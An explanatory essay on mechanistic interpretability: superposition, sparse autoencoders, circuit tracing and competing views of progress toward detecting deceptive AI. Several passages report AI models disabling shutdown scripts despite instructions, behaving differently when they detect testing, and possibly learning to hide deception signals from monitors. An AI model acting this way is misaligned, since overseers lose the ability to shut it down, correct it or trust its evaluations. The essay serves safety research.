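# Where proponents and skeptics of mechanistic interpretability disagree about evidence of progress

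## What mechanistic interpretability tries to do

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying the network's internal parts and how they interact. It began with networks that classify images, but most of it now concerns large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much safety testing studies these models from the outside, by giving them inputs and recording the outputs. Mechanistic researchers instead examine the numbers inside the network while it runs, to find the computation that turned a given input into a given output.

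Mechanistic interpretability is needed because of how developers make AI systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, points out that designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that these systems are "grown more than they are built". If a food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, a programmer wrote code for tipping. But nobody wrote code that makes a language model produce one word rather than another. Instead, a training procedure gradually adjusted billions of numbers until the model's predictions were good.

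### Neurons, layers and activations

A network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each made of many neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and often applies a simple step, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations for each word it processes, and researchers treat these as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. Language models alternate these layers with attention layers, which move information between words, so the model's computation at the end of a sentence can depend on the beginning.

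A model's developer can look up every weight and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Suppose one neuron feeds another with a weight of 0.31. This means that when the first neuron is active, the second tends to become more active. The developer cannot tell from the weight what either neuron responds to, and an answer depends on billions of such weights.

A network's weights become informative once researchers know what its neurons respond to. For *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours working this out, mostly in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, a neuron that detects dog heads, and a neuron that detects cars by combining wheels and windows. To check that the curve neurons detect curves, they tested them on artificial curves at many angles and rotated photographs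 until the neurons stopped firing. They also set the weights of a replacement by hand, based on their understanding of the algorithm, and it behaved much like the original. They called a set of connected parts that together carry out a step of computation a "circuit".

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

InceptionV1 also contained a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no visual property in common. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic, and its weights are hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Polysemanticity was a worse problem in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic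 citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text.

Researchers therefore looked for a different unit, the feature, which is a pattern of activations across one or more neurons that represents something a person can name. They usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have neurons by using directions that overlap.

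*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three features and two neurons. The features are the colours red, green and blue, and the activations of the two neurons are the coordinates of a point on a plane. Each colour has an arrow on this plane. Red points along (1, 0), green along (−1/2, √3/2) and blue along (−1/2, −√3/2), so the arrows are 120 degrees apart. When several colours are present, the network adds their arrows and keeps only the resulting point. To test for a colour, one multiplies the point's coordinates by the matching coordinates of that colour's arrow, adds the two products, and replaces a negative sum with zero.

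| Colours present, at full strength | Stored point | Red reads | Green reads | Blue reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red and green | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test recovers a single colour exactly. When two colours are present at full strength, it recovers each at half strength and doesn't falsely report the third. When all three are present at full strength, the arrows cancel and it recovers nothing. No test could distinguish every mixture, because red at one-third strength and a salmon made of full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue land on the same point. If at most two colours are ever present, each point has only one possible source. Both neurons are polysemantic. The horizontal coordinate, for instance, rises with red and falls with green and with blue.

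The scheme depends on features being sparse, meaning that few are present at a time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks learn this scheme through training. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A real model has room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

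Researchers have not settled whether superposition explains the polysemantic neurons in large language models, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. Such neurons can also arise without superposition, as an example from Bricken and colleagues shows. A network has a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss (the error score that training reduces) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two inputs, even though the network does not use superposition. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*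 (2026), nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features do overlap, researchers need a way to separate them again. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that they train for this purpose. It takes in the activations of one layer, say 512 numbers. Its encoder computes a much longer list from them, with one entry for each feature in a large dictionary, and nearly all the entries are zero. Its decoder rebuilds the original 512 numbers by adding up the directions of the few active features, each multiplied by its strength. In symbols,

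x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where x is the list of activations, dᵢ the direction of feature i, fᵢ the strength of that feature on this input, and b a constant offset. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activations plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), on the total strength of the features. The penalty drives most strengths to zero, and the researcher chooses its weight λ.

The autoencoder finds directions without being given concepts to look for, and a person or another language model then labels each one by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation samples from a 512-neuron layer, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a feature that responds to the word "God" and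 makes "bless", "forbid" and "-zilla" more likely as the next piece of text. According to an automated description, the neuron that contributes most to this feature has nothing to do with God and fires mainly on non-English text.

Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model is fundamentally composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. There is reason for doubt, because methods like theirs can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition to undo, as Barez and colleagues note.

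### The capital of the state containing Dallas

To explain a model's answer, researchers have to identify the model's features and show how they act on each other. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, which completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training text, or it might work out the state and then the capital.

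The researchers trained a relative of the SAE, with 30 million features, to stand in for the model's neurons. They then graphed which active features strengthened which others on this sentence, and grouped features with related meanings by hand. Features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, and features for "capital" strengthened a group that pushes the model towards naming a capital city. The Texas features and this group together strengthened the features that produce "Austin". A shortcut operated alongside this two-step route. The graph describes the stand-in, which only approximates Claude, so the researchers had to test the route in the original model.

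Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what depends on it. Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger version, setting the chosen features to negative values. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model finished the sentence with something other than a capital. Both results fit the graph. If suppression had changed nothing, the conclusion would have been less clear, because models often have redundant pathways and the shortcut alone might have produced the answer.

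Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. If the model uses Texas as an intermediate step to reach Austin, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer to that state's capital. To test this, the researchers ran the sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas and identified the features that represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is more persuasive than the ablation, because damaging a network can spoil an answer in many ways but seldom produces the right answer to a different question.

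A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. Here, a researcher could collect activations from many sentences about American cities, label each with the city's state, and train the probe to name the state. The researcher should test the probe on cities that were not in its training data, since otherwise it might simply learn that Dallas goes with Texas. Success would show that the activations contain information about the state, but the researcher would still have to intervene on the model to show that it uses this information to reach the capital.

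Lindsey and colleagues selected the Dallas example from their successes. They report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and write that even there they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort.

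### From image neurons to circuits and back

Researchers have changed their minds more than once about which parts to study. Around 2014 they began making pictures of what the layers of image networks respond to, and by 2020 Olah and colleagues were tracing circuits from neuron to neuron. Olah and Amodei then left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, where the group turned to language models in 2021 and found most neurons incoherent. Work on toy models offered an explanation for this in 2022, and researchers began using SAEs to get around the problem in 2023. By mid-2024 SAEs worked on models with billions of parameters. Amodei says researchers found over 30 million features in one of them, Claude 3 Sonnet. He also recalls "Golden Gate Claude", a version in which researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Circuit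 tracing, the method behind the Dallas graph, followed in March 2025.

In 2026 part of the field went back to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as SAE features do, and traced circuits directly on neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, calls neurons "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". Nick Cammarata, one of its co-authors, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence for superposition. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses new tests to answer three objections that had led researchers to leave neurons: neurons fire on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from one layer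 to the next, and facts seem to be scattered across many neurons.

### What progress would mean

Researchers who accept the Dallas result can still disagree about whether it is progress, because they want different things from the field. Ambitious interpretability aims to explain fully and rigorously how a network computes. According to Barez and colleagues, its proponents believe that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures, and they judge work by the quality of the explanation.

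Pragmatic interpretability uses any method, whether or not it examines the model's internals, to work on a chosen safety problem, and measures progress by results on a test task. Barez and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it detected signs that it was being tested. Researchers used steering to suppress this awareness of testing and see how the model behaved without it. They did not need to explain how the awareness arises.

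Neither of these guarantees the "brain scan" Amodei hopes for, which would very probably catch a wide range of faults in a model, including a tendency to deceive. Anthropic set a similar goal for 2027.

Researchers in the field disagree about whether progress means better explanations, better results on tasks, or assurance that a model is safe. The Dallas graph is a good, if partial, explanation of one sentence, but it solves no practical problem by itself. A method that gives insight on a quarter of prompts also cannot provide assurance that a model is safe on the rest.

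## What each position would count as success

Amodei hopes for a brain scan that a developer would run on a model as a checkup. In his April 2025 essay, he says it should find tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards), and the model's overall cognitive strengths and weaknesses. The developer would then train the model to correct the faults and scan it again, much as a doctor uses one MRI to diagnose a disease and another to see whether the treatment is working.

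Amodei wants a scan that looks inside the model because deception is the fault that outside tests are worst at finding. In a footnote, he compares questioning a model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. He would therefore count a correct diagnosis as success, with a long list of named features only a means to it. He concedes that the field cannot yet get from features to a diagnosis. Even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, he writes, they would still have to work out how to use that knowledge to reduce risk.

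### Amodei's two dates

"The Urgency of Interpretability" describes two milestones with different dates. Anthropic's goal is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also personally bets that, on the field's current trajectory, interpretability will become a true "MRI for AI" that works on "even very advanced AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic could miss its goal and Amodei could still win his bet. Anthropic could also meet the goal on the models of 2027 without showing that its methods will work on much more capable ones.

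Amodei puts no numbers on "reliably" or "most". "Reliably" might mean nine times in ten or 999 times in 1,000. Nobody has a complete list of the problems in a real model, so researchers can measure whether they have found "most" of them only where someone planted the faults. The goal also sets no limit on false alarms, even though a scan could catch every fault by flagging every model for all of them. Two people could therefore read the same scan results at the end of 2027 and disagree about whether Anthropic had succeeded.

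The dates matter because Amodei describes a race between interpretability and AI capabilities. He expected that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On his figures, the MRI could arrive three to nine years after the systems it should examine. He therefore asks other companies to put more researchers on the problem. He also supports export controls on chips, partly because a lead of a year or two over China could give interpretability time to mature. He says the race is not all-or-nothing, since each advance makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems, so by his reasoning a partial scan is worth having even if it misses both dates.

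### Judging the field by its record

A month later Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott published a reply in AI Frontiers, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They judge the field by what it has produced from more than a decade of work and millions of dollars. They review five lines of research, from early pictures of what neurons respond to through to SAEs, and conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". They present this record as evidence separate from their argument that large models are too complex to reduce to simple mechanisms.

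Their examples show the tests a finding would need to pass. A neuron's apparent meaning should hold up on new texts, a circuit should keep working when the format of the task changes slightly, and a method should beat simple alternatives. An impressive demonstration doesn't count as success until it has passed tests like these. Hendrycks and Hiscott want funders and researchers to scale the work down but not stop it, and to "assume it will not work out" when planning strategy. Someone could follow this advice and still think mechanistic interpretability has a fair chance of success, since a safety plan that doesn't rely on it loses little if it works.

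*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford that defends the field, lists cases in which interpretability led to better systems. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for tracing an image network's decisions and used it to find a classifier that was the best at the time on ImageNet, a standard test. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text, led to improvements in a rival family of models. Other interpretability work improved steering and image models.

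These benefits are real, but most of them made models more capable. Hendrycks and Hiscott judge the field by whether it has explained how AI systems behave and helped make them safe, and a better image classifier is not evidence of either. The improvement in steering comes closest to meeting that standard, but steering is also central to the approach they recommend in place of mechanistic interpretability.

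Representation engineering starts with a high-level property, such as honesty, and looks for the pattern of activity across many neurons that accompanies it. In a simple version, a researcher records a model's activations on honest and dishonest statements and treats the average difference between the two sets as a direction. The researcher can then measure how far a new activation lies along that direction, or use the direction to steer the model toward honesty. None of this requires knowing what any one neuron does or how the parts of a circuit interact. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare the approach to meteorology, where forecasters predict the weather without tracing every molecule in the atmosphere. They also point out that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to them that the organisation of the parts matters more than any part alone.

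Success on this view means that a developer can set a safety objective, measure how well the model's representations comply with it, and adjust them directly. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that representation engineering has already made models more honest, more resistant to attack, and able to unlearn knowledge with dangerous uses. They also argue that Amodei's MRI analogy supports their approach, since a hospital MRI detects blood flow and shows which areas of the brain go with which tasks, but cannot trace a thought from neuron to neuron. Both sides want to examine a model's activations, but they disagree about how detailed that examination has to be.

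### Giving up on high reliability

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, publicly abandoned a standard close to Amodei's when he published *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* in May 2025. He had once accepted the common argument that only inspecting an AI's internal processes can be trusted to reveal deception, because a clever deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find those processes much harder to fake. He now thinks this argument demands more rigour from tests of outward behaviour than interpretability itself can supply. Interpretability tools miss things, so finding no deception in a model does not prove that there is none, and a capable model might learn to make its computation harder to read.

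Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He does not expect people to reach that level for systems far smarter than themselves, whether they use internal methods or outside tests. He makes an exception for breakthroughs by large numbers of AI researchers, because he does not know how to predict what they would find. He wrote the post partly in response to Amodei but later softened its framing, because Amodei had not explicitly claimed that interpretability is the only reliable path.

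Nanda's forecast includes representation engineering. A reader cited a probe-based detector of strategic deception that was 95–99% accurate, and asked whether representation engineering might succeed where mechanistic work had struggled. Nanda replied that he would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in situations unlike their training data, though he thought such confidence might be possible on a well-studied model in a well-studied domain. On this view, a skeptic of circuits who relies on representations instead would face the same limit.

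Nanda would count a more modest result as success. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that finding deceptive AI even "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful. Wiblin summarized Nanda as having gone from expecting a low chance that interpretability would be an "incredibly big deal" to expecting a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal".

For Nanda, an internal method can be useful even if it is less accurate than outside tests, as long as it catches deceptive models that those tests miss. Suppose outside tests miss 10% of deceptive models and an internal check misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 3% of deceptive models pass both. If the internal check misses every model that the outside tests miss, 10% still pass both and the internal check adds nothing.

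### North Stars and proxy tasks

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer models completely. It now aims to help artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, go well. Each project should have a "North Star", a meaningful intermediate goal towards that aim. North Stars usually concern future models, which nobody can study yet, so researchers also choose a proxy task that they can measure on a current model. They judge a proxy task by whether success on it would make them more confident of progress towards the North Star.

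The ultimate goal of one project the team supervised was to control what a model learns from training data that contains misleading cues. For example, a capable model might notice hints that it is in a training environment, and developers cannot always remove such hints. For the proxy task, the researchers tried to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by identifying the directions for unwanted concepts and ablating them. They could check whether the model had learned the cue, so the result did not depend on anyone's opinion of an explanation.

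Proxy tasks can also test understanding. A researcher exploring out of curiosity should stop after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and predict that a specific intervention will have a specific effect on the model's behaviour. If a feature has a causal effect and its label suggests awareness of being tested, the team counts that as fairly weak evidence. It would be more impressed if steering with a direction made from test-related prompts changed how often the model resorted to blackmail.

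The team tells researchers to try the simplest method first, and in one of its own investigations that method was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was solving maths problems on a computer when it learned that the machine would shut it down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts, and hypothesised that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always allowed the shutdown.

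Google DeepMind counts the project as a success even though its researchers never examined an activation, because the question was whether the model's resistance to shutdown had a harmless explanation. The answer may not extend to other models. In follow-up work, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

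The team adopted these rules after what it regards as a mistake. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says he learned little from the first half of that year. The reconstruction error went down, but nobody knew how low it had to go or what a lower error would let them do. The team learned more when it tried SAEs on tasks. They helped researchers discover unexpected things, but did worse than simpler methods at detecting or manipulating concepts the researchers could already name.

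The team still credits the past few years of interpretability with "genuine partial progress". Researchers discovered that models plan ahead and represent whether they recognise a person or place. They also found ways to interpret some of what a model learns during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), and gained insight into why real models deceive or resist shutdown. The team thinks all of this came from incomplete understanding, and that near-complete reverse-engineering remains far out of reach. It regards ambitious work as one bet among several and does not want it to stop, but would judge it as it judges any other work, "via empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error".

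Google DeepMind's test is stricter than what some pragmatists had asked for before. According to *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier online discussion, a research approach should either prove useful on some task and improve over time, or come with a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful. An ambitious project with no results on tasks could meet the second condition, but it would fail Google DeepMind's test until it produced some.

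The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and gives extra weight to work that would pay off in two to five, because it thinks AGI might arrive that soon. A longer timeline would not change its method much, because the team argues that research with frequent feedback would make faster progress even if AGI were 20 years away.

One commenter objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from the most important discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before developing them. The team accepts that undirected research may produce more of the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. It mainly replies that curiosity-driven research already attracts more than its share of researchers.

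The objection also gets some support from the team's favourite example, in which Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic used steering to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. The project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but much less useful during the research. The team replies that his group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so others should be slower to copy it.

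A proxy task can also mislead. The team warns that a lie detector might score perfectly on a test by catching models that write "I should lie now", but still miss a model that deceives strategically. Researchers who choose their own proxy can therefore make real progress on the wrong thing, and the team thinks this also happened when researchers reduced the error of SAEs.

### The case for full understanding

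Within days, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal that Nanda's team had given up. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he gives his personal view that researchers should try to fully understand how neural networks work.

Gao's first reason is an analogy with fixing software. A programmer with a faulty program can have it print some values as it runs and guess what went wrong, but each run reveals only a little, and the resulting picture may mislead. Gao writes that programmers who switch to a debugger, a tool that pauses the program and displays its internal state, suddenly notice wrong assumptions they did not know they were making. Tests of a model's behaviour are like the printed values. A model that behaves well may be trustworthy, or it may be scheming until it has a better opportunity, and the two can look the same from outside. Gao expects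 an account of the mechanism to make them much easier to tell apart.

He also expects AGI to differ greatly from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to it. A developer who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. Google DeepMind's proxy tasks can be criticized on these grounds, because success on a current model is weaker evidence about future models the more they differ from it. The team answers that the first dangerous systems will probably be fairly similar to today's.

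Gao agrees with the pragmatists that a field needs frequent feedback, but thinks ambitious work already has it. He would measure an explanation by how well it can replace the thing it explains. If a researcher believes a feature responds to references to God, they can predict its activations from that description alone, substitute the predictions for the real activations, and see whether the model gets worse. To test an explanation of a circuit, they can scramble whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant. If the model's performance falls, the explanation left something out.

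Gao reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests that researchers can devise. Researchers therefore use weaker tests, and progress means getting good results on stricter ones over time. Gao takes the zero as a sign that the field has a demanding target and plenty of room to improve, though a skeptic could cite it as proof of failure. He does see a problem with incentives, because a result on a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older one, and he wants the field to give much more credit for rigour.

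As an example of progress, Gao compares circuits for language behaviours of roughly similar complexity. One that researchers described in 2022 had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the layers between the attention layers. His group's recent circuits need only about half a dozen channels and neurons.

The circuits from Gao's group also passed a somewhat harder test than the 2022 circuit. To check a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with average activations. If they average over examples of the task itself, the averages can still carry information that all the examples share, which may help an incomplete circuit pass. Gao's group averaged over the model's general training data instead. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is weakened because his group trained new models to have simple circuits, while the 2022 circuit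 came from an existing model.

His next milestone is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. He hopes researchers would learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2. He sets no date and admits that full understanding "might not even be possible", but he thinks the potential benefit is large enough to justify trying despite that uncertainty.

### Whether full understanding is attainable

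A commenter on Gao's post considered three things "full understanding" could mean. One was that a single person could answer any question about the model. The commenter thought this unattainable because a model absorbs more of the world's detail than anyone can hold in mind.

Perhaps the person could instead look up the relevant parts for each question, given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturned it, which again requires an account of the whole. The last option was to give up certainty and ask only for arguments much stronger than pragmatic methods can offer. The commenter had become less hopeful about this too, partly because of self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers switch one off. The commenter added that someone who settled for this might as well call the work pragmatic.

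The objection is strong against the idea that understanding is a state researchers either reach or don't. It is weaker against Gao's metrics, which can show that one explanation is better than another even if none is ever complete. The commenter also liked most of the ambitious projects and thought many of them were more likely to carry over to very different AI systems.

To get around the problem of hidden structure, one reader of Nanda's May post suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Another reader replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed. Nanda accepted that the idea might work under a stricter definition of understanding, but doubted that researchers could reach that level of understanding.

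Another commenter on Gao's post gave a different reason to keep trying. If developers use an internal signal of deception to correct a model, they may teach it to hide the signal, which limits how far pragmatic methods can go. Better understanding might let them correct the cause of the deception. The commenter would call a project promising if it could produce results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Many projects that look unproductive on Google DeepMind's schedule could meet that standard.

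### The same results under four standards

Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing tests. When researchers steered the model using a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. People could accept these numbers, and accept that the direction represented awareness of being tested, and still disagree about whether the result is progress.

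For Google DeepMind, this is a clear success because a simple method repaired a broken safety test. Hendrycks and Hiscott could count it in favour of representation engineering, because it used one high-level direction and no circuit. By Gao's standard, it leaves the important question open, because nobody can explain why the direction works or predict when it will stop working. By Amodei's standard, it is one useful diagnosis, but it does not show how many other problems the researchers missed.

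The verdicts on Gao's small circuits are nearly the opposite. Gao counts them as progress because they are simpler than the 2022 circuit and passed a harder test. They count for little under Google DeepMind's standard until they help with a task, and Hendrycks and Hiscott would want to see whether the method works on large models. They would matter to Amodei if they led to a better scan. More experiments could show whether the circuits are accurate, but not whether accuracy is the right measure of progress.

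What people count as success also depends on when they expect dangerous systems to arrive. Someone who expects them in three years has little use for an interpretable GPT-1, however rigorous. A person who thinks they are 20 years away, and will be unlike today's models, may value the interpretable GPT-1 more than a method that works only on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Position | Unit of progress | What it discounts | Time horizon |
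|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Problems that a scan of the model correctly diagnoses | A model's good behaviour in outside tests, taken alone | 2027 for Anthropic's goal; 2030–2035 for the "MRI for AI" |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Findings that last, and direct control of high-level properties | Impressive demonstrations that nobody has retested | No deadline; they judge the record to date |
| Google DeepMind | Results on a proxy task, compared with simpler methods | Lower approximation error with no benefit on a task | About 10 years, with extra weight on the next 2–5 |
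| Gao | Simpler explanations that pass stricter tests | Fixes that work for unknown reasons | No date; an interpretable GPT-1 is the next milestone |

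## Whether a large model can be explained at all

Gao admits that full understanding of a neural network may be impossible. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it probably is, and their AI Frontiers article gives reasons that do not depend on the field's record. The reasons amount to an argument with five premises:

1. Large models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly, and scientists seldom explain such systems part by part.
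2. A model's abilities lie in its weights, which fill terabytes in the most advanced models.
3. A usable explanation has to fit in a human mind, ideally in short-term memory.
4. An explanation that short is a compression of the model, and compression loses the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer.
5. Rare cases are often where the danger lies.

If all five are true, any explanation short enough to use leaves out much of what a safety team needs to know.

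### From terabytes to a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distil a terabyte-sized model into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, about a billionth of its size. If someone could, they add, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

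Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, makes the point precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a given function. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a model's behaviour has K bits. Any explanation shorter than K bits that predicts the model's output for every input must be wrong on at least one, because otherwise it would itself be a shorter program for the same behaviour.

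This proof has little to do with a model's file size, which alone does not show how long an explanation must be. The size of the weights puts an upper limit on K, but K could be much smaller, and no general method can compute it. For example, a text file of the first trillion digits of pi fills a terabyte, yet a program of a few lines can print it. Nobody expects a language model to be compressed that far. The theorem also does not tell us how many inputs the explanation gets wrong or whether any of them matter.

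Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. By "completely faithful" they mean that one can calculate the probability of every output from the explanation, to any precision. Leaving out a logarithmic term and a constant, their inequality is

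ℓ + log(1/Q) ≥ C

where ℓ is the length in bits of the explanation for one input, Q is the probability the model gives to a particular output, and C is the length of the shortest program that produces this output from the input. The inequality holds because someone who knows all the probabilities can give each output a code name, with the shortest names for the likeliest outputs. An output's name takes about log(1/Q) bits. The explanation and the name together are enough to reproduce the output, so they cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. A good model makes log(1/Q) small, and if C is still large, the explanation has to be long.

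### Short answers to single questions

The inequality applies to explanations of one input at a time, but it doesn't rule out the Dallas graph, because the model's output there is a single word. If the model chooses among 100,000 pieces of text, 17 bits are enough to specify any of them, so C is tiny and the inequality requires almost nothing of the explanation. The bound can be much larger for a long output, such as a computer program. It can also be larger if the explanation has to reproduce every activation along the way, which Suzuki and Wang allow for by treating internal values as part of the output.

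Rao also shows that explanations can be much shorter if they only need to cover similar inputs. Suppose a model's output changes by at most 1 for each unit of distance between inputs. The output at one input then matches the output at any input within a distance of 0.1 to within 0.1, so one number is enough for that region. If each coordinate is between 0 and 1, covering every input this way takes roughly 100 numbers for two coordinates and 10 billion for ten. Some functions that change this gradually have much shorter descriptions, such as the average of ten numbers, which takes one line to describe.

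A single number is a poor explanation even when it is accurate, because it gives no reason for the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore ask for more than correct predictions, and count an explanation as faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's own. The Dallas graph is meant to match those steps, and neither theorem rules out such a graph that is both short and correct.

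The compression argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt that a whole model can have a short, exact explanation, but little reason to doubt that single questions about it can have short answers. Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for an application. They also want regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

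### Rare cases

Neither theorem shows that a short explanation fails on rare cases in particular. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Bob Rehder of New York University, who wrote that explaining leads learners to look for general patterns and may make them overlook exceptions. This is a risk, but people can choose what a short explanation keeps. A one-page summary of a medical record can omit a thousand normal readings and still mention the patient's one severe allergy.

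The doctor can do this because they know that allergies are dangerous, but interpretability researchers often do not know which details of a model are dangerous. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), gives the example of a feature that responds to guns. The feature might mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it can recognise a dangerous gun. A model can also deceive people through a combination of parts that are each harmless. Segerie therefore thinks that even a complete list of features would not show whether a model was safe.

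In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, Dmitry Vaintrob replies that deception is a high-level behaviour. If only a few such behaviours are active for each word a model writes, a monitor could check those few every time without explaining the rest of the model. Vaintrob offers this as a plausible story and does not claim that it will probably work, but a plausible story is enough to answer someone who says that interpretability cannot work.

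### Weather, brains and networks

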